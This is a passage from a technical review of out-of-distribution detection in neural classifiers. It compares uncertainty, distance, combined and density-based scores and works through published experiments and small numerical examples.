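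A detector might also be right to reject some uncertain ImageNet images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds a set of near-OOD images from verified labelling errors in ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues count the multi-label images as ID because they come from the same distribution as the training data. By that reasoning, a mislabelled photograph that shows none of the thousand classes would also be ID, although a detector of unseen classes should reject it.

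Classification errors produce a similar overlap. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) calls the poor separation between misclassified known images and OOD images an overlooked limitation of existing detectors. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which examines classifiers trained with partly wrong labels, traces the overlap mainly to low-confidence mistakes, which make up 93.2% of the misclassified known images in its pooled results. Rejecting such an image can be useful because its predicted label is wrong, but the detector has then found a classification error rather than an unknown class.

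### Confident labels for unseen classes

The opposite error is for a network to be confident about a kind of image it was not trained on. Li and colleagues show this with the "striped" category of Textures, a dataset of surfaces and patterns. All the logit-based scores they tried performed about as well as chance on this category, and the networks were as confident about stripes as about ImageNet's own classes. ImageNet includes zebras and tigers, so a network may have learned to treat stripes as strong evidence for particular animals, but the test does not establish the cause.

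In a smaller experiment that reverses the roles in the airplane example, Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small early network, on automobiles and trucks from CIFAR-10 and then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", and its confidence in the dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence in real trucks.

These cases show that confident mistakes happen, but not how often. To measure that, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks, trained or pre-trained in various ways, with ImageNet as the known data and three collections of unseen images: ImageNet-OOD, Textures, and the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, detectors using the maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the unseen images on average. Those using the largest logit, the entropy or the energy score also accepted more than 60% on average.

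Results vary widely around the averages. With the largest logit as the score, ResNet-18 accepted 84.6% of ImageNet-OOD, while ViT-G/14 DINOv2 accepted 34.4% of Textures. Across all 14 networks, detectors using this score accepted about 49% of Textures, so detectors do not accept most unseen images in every dataset.

Li and colleagues attribute the high figures to unseen images with low uncertainty. But uncertain known images, such as those with several valid labels, also raise FPR@95. AUROC is less sensitive to these images and makes the problem look less severe. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) report an FPR@95 of 72.5% and an AUROC of 78.8% for the maximum softmax probability of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The score therefore helps distinguish unseen classes from known ones, but not well enough for a system that must catch most unseen inputs without rejecting many known ones.

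The two errors also differ in how far better training could remove them. A perfect cat-dog classifier would still split its probability for a picture of both animals, so that error is unavoidable when the detector uses the maximum softmax probability. Confidence about an airplane is avoidable, because the training loss does not determine the classifier's output for airplanes. Irreducibility therefore follows from the training objective only for ambiguous known inputs, although Li and colleagues describe both errors as irreducible.

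### Dogs shown to a network that knows cats

Li and colleagues' clearest test of distance scores uses a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks. The network reached 95% accuracy on these classes and was then tested on dogs. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by recognising little more than an animal, so it does not need to learn the features that separate cats from dogs. In a plot of the features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

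Here the airplane is a known class and the dog is an unknown one, but the reason for the failure is the same. If dogs had been a fourth known class, learning to separate them from cats would have reduced the loss, much as using wings to recognise a flying fox reduced it for the earlier network.

A classifier trained on three classes has to learn very few distinctions, so the test favours Li and colleagues' argument. They also show a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet whose features for an unseen class overlap with those of a known one, which suggests that the problem can persist even with a thousand classes. Neither plot proves that the features coincide, because each shows only two dimensions of a vector with hundreds. Likewise, the AUROC of 0.537 shows that one score failed, not that the features lack the information needed to detect unseen classes. To estimate how much of this information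 the features contain, Li and colleagues separately trained oracle classifiers on features from both known and unseen images.

### Combining the two kinds of score

If uncertainty scores and distance scores fail on different inputs, adding them might detect unknowns that one of them misses. Li and colleagues tried this with a simple method, Hybrid-Add, which rescales the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability to comparable ranges and adds them. It improved detection on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage over the separate scores on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, did not consistently beat the separate scores either.

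Combining scores cannot separate inputs that have the same features. If an airplane and a cat have the same feature vector, each score has the same value for both, and so does any combination of the scores.

When the features do differ, combining scores can work better than Li and colleagues' results suggest. Yang, Kim and Bahk start from the observation that the logit of the predicted class depends only on the part of the feature vector that points along that class's weight vector w. They split the features into this part and a remainder perpendicular to it:

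$$h=h_{\parallel}+h_{\perp},\qquad h_{\parallel}=\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

They found that the remainders of known images tend to point in a direction typical of their class, while those of unseen images do not. Their method, CORE, measures the cosine of the angle between an image's remainder and the average remainder of the predicted class. It then puts this cosine and the energy score on a common scale and adds them.

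Suppose the weight vector is (1, 0) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "dog", and a typical cat has the features (2, 1). An airplane with the features (2, −1) gets the same logits as the cat, 2 and −2, so no score based on logits alone can separate them. Their remainders are (0, 1) for the cat and (0, −1) for the airplane. If (0, 1) is the average direction for cats, the cosine with that direction is 1 for the cat and −1 for the airplane. An airplane with the features (2, 1) would still be mistaken for a cat, because its features are identical to the typical cat's.

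Yang, Kim and Bahk compared CORE with 16 other scores, using five networks and 40 pairs of known and unseen datasets. CORE's AUROC averaged 84.9%, against 80.6% for the energy score alone, and CORE ranked first for three of the five networks. This result is evidence against Li and colleagues' general doubts about hybrid methods, but CORE's advantage over the best distance scores is smaller. MDS++, a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales each feature vector to length one, averaged 83.6% without using the logits.

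Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute CORE's reliability to its two scores failing almost independently, because the scores come from perpendicular parts of the features. But scores from perpendicular vectors can still be correlated, and Yang, Kim and Bahk measured a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 between these two. Both scores will therefore tend to fail on some of the same unseen images.

### A test on language

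Li and colleagues also tested a text classifier, the language model BART trained on the Multi-NLI dataset. Each Multi-NLI example is a pair of statements, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on Multi-NLI. For OOD data, they used SNLI, whose text comes from image captions, and QNLI, adapted from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia.

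At thresholds that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI examples, four logit-based scores accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of SNLI examples. A random score would also accept 95%, so the four scores could not distinguish the datasets at these thresholds.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the detector is for. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so moving between them is mainly a covariate shift. If BART labels a pair of captions correctly, most users would want the detector to accept the pair. Li and colleagues themselves recommend that classifiers cope with mild covariate shifts instead of flagging them. By that standard, accepting an SNLI example is an error only if BART mislabels it, so the relevant measure is BART's accuracy on SNLI, not the detector's ability to recognise image captions.

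Researchers disagree more generally about the goal of OOD detection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call the task "notoriously ill-defined" and note that earlier work aimed to find new classes, while some recent work aims to find failures, including those due to covariate shift. *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) defines OOD relative to the deployed model, which groups misclassified and OOD examples together. Under that definition, there would be no reason to reject an SNLI pair that BART handles well.

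QNLI is better evidence for Li and colleagues because the task changes. Each example pairs a question with a sentence, and the label records whether the sentence contains the answer. BART's three labels do not properly fit this task, yet detectors using the four scores accepted between 82.6% and 88.4% of the examples. These figures come from Li and colleagues' detailed table, but their main text says above 92%.

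### When the benchmark is at fault

Some apparent detection failures are caused by errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. The benchmark treated memos as an unseen class, but the network's training data and the detector's reference data both included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

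Balachandran discusses Li and colleagues and calls the two findings complementary. Researchers can correct a contaminated benchmark, but the limitation that Li and colleagues describe remains on clean data. Balachandran also found such a limitation. In 19 clean settings, a diagnostic classifier with access to unseen examples separated them from known ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without that access matched it.

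Contamination of this kind cannot explain Li and colleagues' three-class result, because the training data contained no dogs. It also appears to be rare. Balachandran's test for it flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of known and unseen datasets. That pair was CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, whose classes are hard to separate anyway.

The corrected results also show how much a detector's success can vary. For three other document classes that Balachandran held out of training, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC between 0.862 and 0.914, although its networks had also been pre-trained broadly on documents. In a similar experiment with newsgroup posts, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on one held-out topic, Macintosh hardware, even though the diagnostic classifier reached 0.882. Someone with examples of only the known classes would have had no direct way to predict that the detectors would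 work on memos but fail on posts about Macintosh hardware.

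## The view that classifiers detect unseen classes well enough as a side effect

Training gives a classifier no incentive to recognise airplanes, but it can still help detect them if it happens to respond differently to airplanes than to pets. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) set out to prove that networks become overconfident in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, but their measurements on real images also support this more favourable view. They trained ordinary networks, each on one dataset, and recorded the average top softmax probability on new images from that dataset and on images from others.

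| Trained on | Tested on | Average top probability, known | Average top probability, unfamiliar | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 99.1% | 65.4% | 0.972 | 12.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 99.1% | 82.1% | 0.883 | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.9% | 80.0% | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.9% | 76.4% | 0.856 | 71.5% |
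| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 56.0% | 0.718 | 85.6% |

In every row the network is less confident about the unfamiliar images. Whether the difference is large enough depends on the use. If a person checks photographs starting with the most suspicious, an AUROC of 0.85 saves a good deal of work. But a driving system that must catch nearly every unfamiliar object cannot use a detector that accepts three quarters of them as familiar.

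### Fewer familiar features

To explain the lower confidence, *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on the largest logit succeed mainly because unseen objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them.

Many of a network's features are positive when some pattern is present in the image and zero otherwise. The logit for "cat" is a weighted sum of these features. An image of a cat activates many of the features with positive weights, while an image of an airplane activates fewer and so gets a smaller "cat" logit. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, Dietterich and Guyer found that an average image of a known class had about ten features with a value above 1, and an average image of the four held-out classes had about six. Suppose that each such feature adds 0.4 to the logit for "cat", and that the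 logit for "dog" is 1. The cat image then gets a "cat" logit of 4 and a probability of 95%, while the airplane image gets 2.4 and 80%.

The missing features should belong to the object, not its background. To check this, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and airplanes, and held out seven others, including cats. They blurred the object but not the background in each known image and noted which features changed. They then took the held-out image with the lowest top logit and compared each feature's contribution with its average for known images. The contributions totalled about 7.5 less than average, and features that respond to the presence of a familiar object accounted for 6.2 of that shortfall. Across all 857 held-out images, the same group of features explained almost all the variation in the score.

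This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the network in the experiment was a weak detector, with an AUROC of 0.67. Dietterich and Guyer obtained better results elsewhere, with 0.883 on CIFAR-10, 0.757 on CIFAR-100, and, for ImageNet, 0.818 on an easier set of unseen classes and 0.732 on a harder one.

If the hypothesis is right that detection depends on familiar features, a network that learns more of them should detect more unseen classes. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten unseen classes from CIFAR-100, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. Scoring images by the largest logit among the original ten classes gave an AUROC of 0.757 for the first network and 0.886 for the second. Similarly, adding the flying fox as a known class in the worked example made wings relevant, so the classifier could detect an airplane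 as unknown.

This explanation also predicts failures. Hiding most of a cat removes familiar features, so a detector may reject it even though the class is known. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred known objects with sharp unseen ones, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. If a photograph shows a cat in front of an airplane, the cat activates all the usual features and the detector accepts the picture, even if airplanes are an unknown class.

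A wolf is hard to recognise as new because it has most of a dog's features. In the blurring experiment, the held-out images with the highest logits activated the familiar features more strongly than the average known image did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for mistaking similar new classes for known ones. Detection based on familiarity therefore works best for far OOD images, which have few of the learned features.

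Some researchers have tried to add the missing evidence of novelty. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that a detector that relies only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies made up of features the network does not represent well, and proposes treating the unexplained part of an observation as a signal of novelty. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small learned weights help separate known classes but suppress features that could reveal unknown ones. The worked example contained an extreme case, in which the wings were present in the feature vector but had a weight of zero. COSTARR uses the features both before and after this weighting, and both contributed to its results in their experiments.

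Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the Mahalanobis score would do worse than the largest logit, because it doesn't select the features relevant to each class. In their tests it did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and 0.635 and 0.515 on the two ImageNet sets. But in Yang, Kim and Bahk's later comparison, a Mahalanobis score on features scaled to length one beat the energy score on average, so the earlier result may not hold for distance scores in general.

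### Drift towards a constant

A related tendency appears in the softmax probabilities themselves. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often approach a fixed value as inputs become less familiar. This value is close to the best prediction a network could make without looking at the input, which they define as

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

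Here N is the number of training examples, y_i are their labels, and 𝓛 is the training loss. With cross-entropy, the solution is each class's share of the training set. The predictions of a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs should therefore drift towards 50% for each class, and a detector using the maximum softmax probability would reject them.

Drift towards the constant lowers confidence only if the constant is uncertain, as it is when every class has the same number of training examples. If nine in ten training photographs show cats, the constant is 90% "cat", and a photograph of an airplane still gets a confident label even when the network's output moves all the way to the constant.

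Kang and colleagues trace the drift through the layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, a number that doesn't depend on the input. In a trained network, the features of known images lie mostly in the few directions for which the weights produce large outputs. Features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside those directions, so they are smaller after the multiplication than those of known images. Over successive layers, the part of the signal that comes from the photograph fades and the biases increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues then calculated what their networks would output if that part were zero at a late layer, and the result closely matched the constant.

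They tested the trend on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by how well a small separate model could learn to distinguish it from the training data. The more unfamiliar the test set was, the closer the original network's predictions were to the constant. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to mislead a network, were an exception.

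Most of these tests concern covariate shift, such as photographs of cars under increasing noise, so they support the same expectation for airplanes only by analogy. Kang and colleagues prove that the output of a deep ReLU network, which replaces negative values with zero between layers, is small if the features at any layer fall outside a single narrow direction. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that the features of real unfamiliar images do so, and their measurements support the hypothesis.

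### An airplane scaled up

The overconfidence theorem of Hein and colleagues appears to contradict the drift. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input x by an ever larger factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logits are

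$$z(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a$$

where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed. The differences between logits grow in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the leading class approaches one. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical rows in V. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) gives a related result for training by gradient descent, in which the predictions of very wide ReLU networks become linear along every direction from the origin.

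A network with two hidden units is enough to produce both tendencies. Let x₁ measure cat-like patterns in a picture and x₂ dog-like ones, and let

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-0.2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-0.2)$$

with logits of 6h₁ for "cat" and 6h₂ for "dog". A typical cat at (1, 0) gets a probability of 99.2% for "cat", and a typical dog at (0, 1) gets the same for "dog". An airplane has a little of both patterns and lies at (0.3, 0.1). The table follows it as we multiply both measurements by α.

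| α | Input | Hidden units | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.15, 0.05) | (0, 0) | 50% |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0) | 64.6% |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0) | 91.7% |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.1) | 97.3% |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.3, 0.3) | 99.8% |
| 10 | (3, 1) | (2.8, 0.8) | more than 99.99% |

In the first row neither unit is active, so the network outputs its constant, an even split. At its ordinary size, the airplane weakly activates one familiar feature and gets a low probability. From α = 2 onwards, it stays in a single region where the difference between the logits is exactly 1.2α, so the network's confidence approaches one as α grows.

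Pixel values are bounded, which limits α for images. If neither measurement can exceed 1, α cannot exceed 10/3. At that limit, the airplane's probability of "cat" is 98.2%, just below the typical cat's, and its largest logit is 4.8, the same as the cat's. The bound keeps images out of the range where the theorem guarantees overconfidence, but in this example it leaves almost no margin between the airplane's scores and the cat's.

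Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before real networks became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the resulting images were invalid because their pixel values were outside the permitted range. When the researchers moved the values back into range, more than 98% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. Networks can therefore be overconfident in this way on valid images, at least when those images are distorted noise.

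The two results concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues keep its direction and increase its size, whereas Kang and colleagues' theory limits its size and considers features that point away from the directions the network uses. The drift described by Kang and colleagues is the better guide to ordinary photographs that have little in common with the known classes. Hein and colleagues' theorem matters for inputs without a natural upper limit, such as readings from a faulty sensor. Neither result protects against an attacker. By slightly modifying noise images within the pixel range, Hein and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 network's average top probability on them to 100%, with an AUROC of 0.035. The results also don't help with an airplane image whose input size is normal but which happens to have a cat's features.

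### Labels and useful features

Labels of known classes may also improve the features used for detection. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares features learned with and without these labels. It represents images of the known classes as a graph. Without labels, edges connect altered versions of the same photograph, such as a cropped copy and a blurred one. Labels add edges between photographs of the same class. A standard calculation on the graph, equivalent to training a network with a contrastive loss, then gives connected images similar features.

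In an example from Du and colleagues, the known classes are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx, and the unseen class is a third, the Scottish Fold. Without labels, the features of all three breeds may overlap because the cats look alike. Training with labels separates the two known breeds into their own groups, which can leave the Scottish Fold outside both. Dogs may already be separate from the cats without labels, so labels help less when dogs are the unseen class.

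Their theorem expresses this as a lower bound on how much labels reduce the error of a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on features of both known and unseen images. Under the theorem's conditions, the bound increases as unseen images become more strongly connected to known ones, so labels should help most with near OOD. However, the theorem compares upper limits on the errors with and without labels, rather than the errors themselves.

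With CIFAR-100 as the known data, labels raised the probe's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 85.9% to 89.0%. On house numbers, the probe was almost perfect with or without labels. Du and colleagues also trained the probe on a general collection of images and tested it on datasets it had not seen. In that test, labels raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points, though only to 67.7%.

Unlike an ordinary detector, the probe trains on examples from the unseen classes, so its AUROC measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the features. Du and colleagues also used a contrastive loss, while most classifiers use cross-entropy. Their result is still relevant to Li and colleagues' three-class network, whose features for dogs and cats overlapped. Training with labels need not make near-OOD features overlap, and under some conditions it separates them better than training without labels. But even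 with features learned from labels, the probe accepted 58% of CIFAR-10 images at the usual threshold, although it had trained on other images from that dataset.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect more?

If classifiers learn to detect unseen classes as a side effect, more accurate classifiers might detect them better. Vaze and colleagues made this case in 2022 in "Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?" They found that accuracy on known classes correlated with the ability to recognise unseen ones, and that scoring inputs by a well-trained classifier's largest logit could match more specialised methods. Developers already work to improve accuracy, so the finding suggested that detection would improve without extra effort.

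*One Model, Many Behaviors*, published in January 2026, tests this more strictly. Several earlier studies compared networks with different architectures, and architecture can affect accuracy and detection separately. The 2026 study instead uses 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet, and evaluates 21 detectors on each with eight datasets of unfamiliar images.

Accuracy and detection rose together only among the less accurate networks. For networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, which labels 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Most of these networks were trained to resist adversarial attacks. At or above the standard accuracy, the correlation was −0.08, and across all the networks it was 0.04, which is practically zero. Vaze and colleagues' rule therefore does not hold in the range where developers now try to improve their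 models.

The study attributes the decline partly to techniques that raise accuracy by blending training images or softening their labels. These can compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so the logits of known and unseen images overlap more. That fits the familiarity hypothesis, because a detector can use the lower logit of an unseen airplane only if the logit of a known cat is clearly higher.

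The same training also affects detectors differently. The choice of unseen data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained another 21%. SCALE, which modifies a network's activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, but its results fell sharply with some newer training methods. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics from early and late layers, ranked second, and its results varied much less.

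The study separates known images that a network labels correctly from those it labels wrongly. Its figures for three detectors, across all 56 networks and every type of unseen data, show how much this distinction matters. The overall figure for the maximum softmax probability is an estimate, explained below.

| Score | Correctly labelled known vs unseen | Wrongly labelled known vs unseen | All known vs unseen | Correctly vs wrongly labelled known |
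|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.72% | 67.70% | about 85.4% | 84.75% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13% | 83.96% | 87.93% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | about 89.7% | 50.03% |

These AUROCs are respectable, but they are averages over unseen data that include handwritten digits and artificial test images as well as photographs of objects that resemble ImageNet classes. The photographs are harder to detect as unseen, and an average does not show this difference.

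Since AUROC compares a random known image with a random unseen one, the overall figure for a single network is a weighted average of the first two columns:

$$\text{AUROC}=a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where a is the network's accuracy. The nearest-neighbour figures imply an accuracy of about 77%, which gives the estimate of 85.4% for the maximum softmax probability.

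The formula also shows why accuracy and detection can rise together even if a network gets no better at recognising airplanes. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% moves a tenth of the known images from the second column to the first. If the figures in the columns stay the same, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rises by 2.3 points, while GRAM's hardly changes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the study found the same rise and fall among correctly labelled images alone.

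### Rejecting wrong predictions

In the same table, the maximum softmax probability separates unseen images from correctly labelled known ones slightly better than nearest neighbours and GRAM do. It falls behind them overall only because it gives low scores to known images that the network has labelled wrongly. The usual benchmark counts every rejected known image as an error, so nearest neighbours and GRAM gain their advantage by accepting these misclassified images.

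A user might not want that advantage. If a network labels a small dog "cat", the label is as useless as it would be on an airplane, and a system that withholds both labels is working as intended. Failure detection, which Yang and colleagues distinguish from the detection of new classes, aims to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, whatever the cause of the error.

The ranking reverses when the goal is to reject wrong predictions. If half of those predictions concern known animals and half concern unseen objects, the AUROC for failure detection is the average of the first and last columns: 87.7% for the maximum softmax probability, 76.1% for nearest neighbours and 69.9% for GRAM. The maximum softmax probability, the simplest score, would lead with any other mixture too, because it has the highest figure in both columns. GRAM is no better than chance at finding classification errors,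 which helps it on a new-class benchmark but hurts it here. Three scores out of 21 are too few to show that newer detectors generally improve in this way, but they show that a higher benchmark result can come with worse rejection of wrong answers.

Kang and colleagues build this goal into training. They train a network to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, choosing a label without looking at the photograph gives an average reward of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so abstaining is better. If the network's predictions on an unfamiliar input drift towards these averages, it abstains, even though it saw no examples of unfamiliar inputs in training. On four datasets, these networks abstained more often as inputs became less familiar and received more reward than standard classifiers. But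 the standard classifiers always chose a label, so part of the gain came from being able to abstain.

Failure detection, which aims to reject wrong labels, answers part of Li and colleagues' case against uncertainty scores, because users want an uncertain image of a known class rejected when its label is wrong. But if airplanes are an unseen class, every label the network can give one is wrong, so a network that labels an airplane "cat" with 99.3% confidence fails at both failure detection and detecting unseen classes.

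## The view that one should model the inputs, or the uncertainty about the model

When a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs labels an airplane "cat" with 99.3% confidence, its label probability doesn't help detect that the airplane is unknown. Two other proposals use the same training photographs and need no examples of unknown classes. One is to learn the density p(x) of the known inputs and reject any input whose density is low. The other is to keep many classifiers that all fit the known data and reject inputs on which they disagree.

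### Rejecting improbable photographs

Christopher Bishop argued in 1994 for modelling p(x), the density of the inputs. Where p(x) is low, a classifier has had few training examples, so there is little reason to trust its label. The density also measures how common such an input is among cats and dogs, which the label probability does not.

In theory, the equal-loss argument does not apply to density estimation. A density must integrate to one, so a model that gives some probability to airplanes has less left for cats and dogs, and its training loss rises. But a model that puts a thousandth of its probability outside the support of the training distribution raises its average loss by only about 0.001. If it concentrates that thousandth in a small enough region, the density there can be higher than at any cat.

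Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, compared the densities that such models give to familiar and foreign images. Their main model, Glow, is a normalising flow, an invertible neural network f that turns each image into a vector of the same length. Training fits these vectors to a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian, and the density of an image is

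$$p(x)=p_z(f(x))\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. The table gives densities in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower figures mean more probable images.

| Trained on | New images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
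|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Clothing | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

Both models assigned higher density to images from a different dataset than to images like those they were trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of about 1.1 bits per value adds up to roughly 3,300 bits per image. For a typical pair, the density of the house-number image is about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of the CIFAR-10 photograph.

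Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five separately trained flows did not remove it. The most probable images were of a single flat colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension. However, the reversal occurs in only one direction, as a flow trained on house numbers does not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

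Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation around them. If two datasets share a mean, the difference between their average log densities under a model is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\text{Tr}\!\left(H\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\right)$$

where q is the foreign dataset, Σ_q and Σ_p are the two covariance matrices, and H contains the second derivatives of the model's log density at the mean. Near a peak these derivatives are negative, so a dataset with smaller variance gets the higher density. The house numbers vary 11% to 21% less than CIFAR-10 in each of the three colour channels. The approximation is crude, but it led to a prediction that Nalisnick and colleagues could check. Moving every pixel towards mid-grey reduces the variance, and it did raise the density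 of both datasets.

A small calculation shows how a modest difference in variance can have such a large effect. Suppose a known input consists of independent measurements with mean 0 and variance 1, and unseen inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.8. With one measurement, the exact density has an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. With 3,072 measurements, the AUROC is practically zero, because the small differences add up and almost every unseen input lies closer to the centre than almost every known one. A better density model would not help, because this calculation already uses the exact density.

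Real images may be different. No CIFAR-10 photograph shows a house number, so the true density of CIFAR-10 could be zero at every image of one. In a 2021 paper, Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath assume that the two kinds of image do not overlap. If they are right, the reversal must come from badly estimated densities.

### The same photographs in other units

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would remain even with no estimation error. A density measures probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the units. If z = f(x) is another way of recording the same information, then for a single measurement

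$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose x is the average brightness of a pet photograph, between 0 and 1, and its probability density is 2x, so brighter photographs are more common. Recording x² or x³ instead of x loses no information, since anyone can recover x from either.

| Brightness x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

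With x, the dark photograph looks nine times as unusual as the bright one. With x², the two look equally ordinary, and with x³, the bright one looks more unusual. All three densities are exact and describe the same photographs.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the true density is positive everywhere on a convex space, a suitable invertible change of coordinates can turn it into nearly any positive score. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a familiar input and a strange one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping all images to a standard Gaussian, as Glow tries to do, therefore does not determine which images are strange.

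Le Lan and Dinh hold that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer however one records the input, since whether an object is an anomaly is a fact about the object. They largely accept the objection that nobody chooses coordinates in order to mislead a detector, but point out that camera sensors, image processing and resizing all transform the data for reasons unrelated to anomalies. Their theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often detectors go wrong when given ordinary pixel values.

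It is also less decisive if the known and unknown images do not overlap, because a density of zero stays zero under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every image possible. But with so little noise, a house number would still have an extremely low density under CIFAR-10, so the reply does not account for why an exact model in ordinary pixel values would give the house number a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

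Comparing two densities removes the dependence on coordinates. How likely an input is to be OOD is determined by the ratio q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of unknown inputs and p is the density of known ones. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Using p(x) alone gives the same ranking as this ratio with a constant q, which amounts to assuming that unknown inputs are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the engineer uses. Any other choice of q requires a guess about what the unknown inputs are like.

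### Two bell curves

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how much p(x) can differ from what a detector needs. Known inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, and unseen inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A density model whose only adjustable parameter is its mean μ fits the known data best at μ = 0.

At μ = 0, the density falls with the distance from zero in either direction. A known input X therefore scores higher than an unseen input Y if |X| < |Y|, which is the case when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both of these are Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent, so

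$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi(\sqrt2)^2+\left(1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\right)^2\approx 0.855$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model becomes an ever worse description of the known data, but its density eventually falls steadily from left to right over all the inputs that occur. A known input then scores higher whenever X < Y, which has probability Φ(√2), or about 0.921. No detector can do better here, because the ratio of the two densities also depends only on how far to the right an input lies.

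So the worst density model is the best detector, but only because the unseen inputs lie on the right. The table also shows the case where they lie on the left.

| Model mean μ | AUROC, unseen inputs around 2 | AUROC, unseen inputs around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
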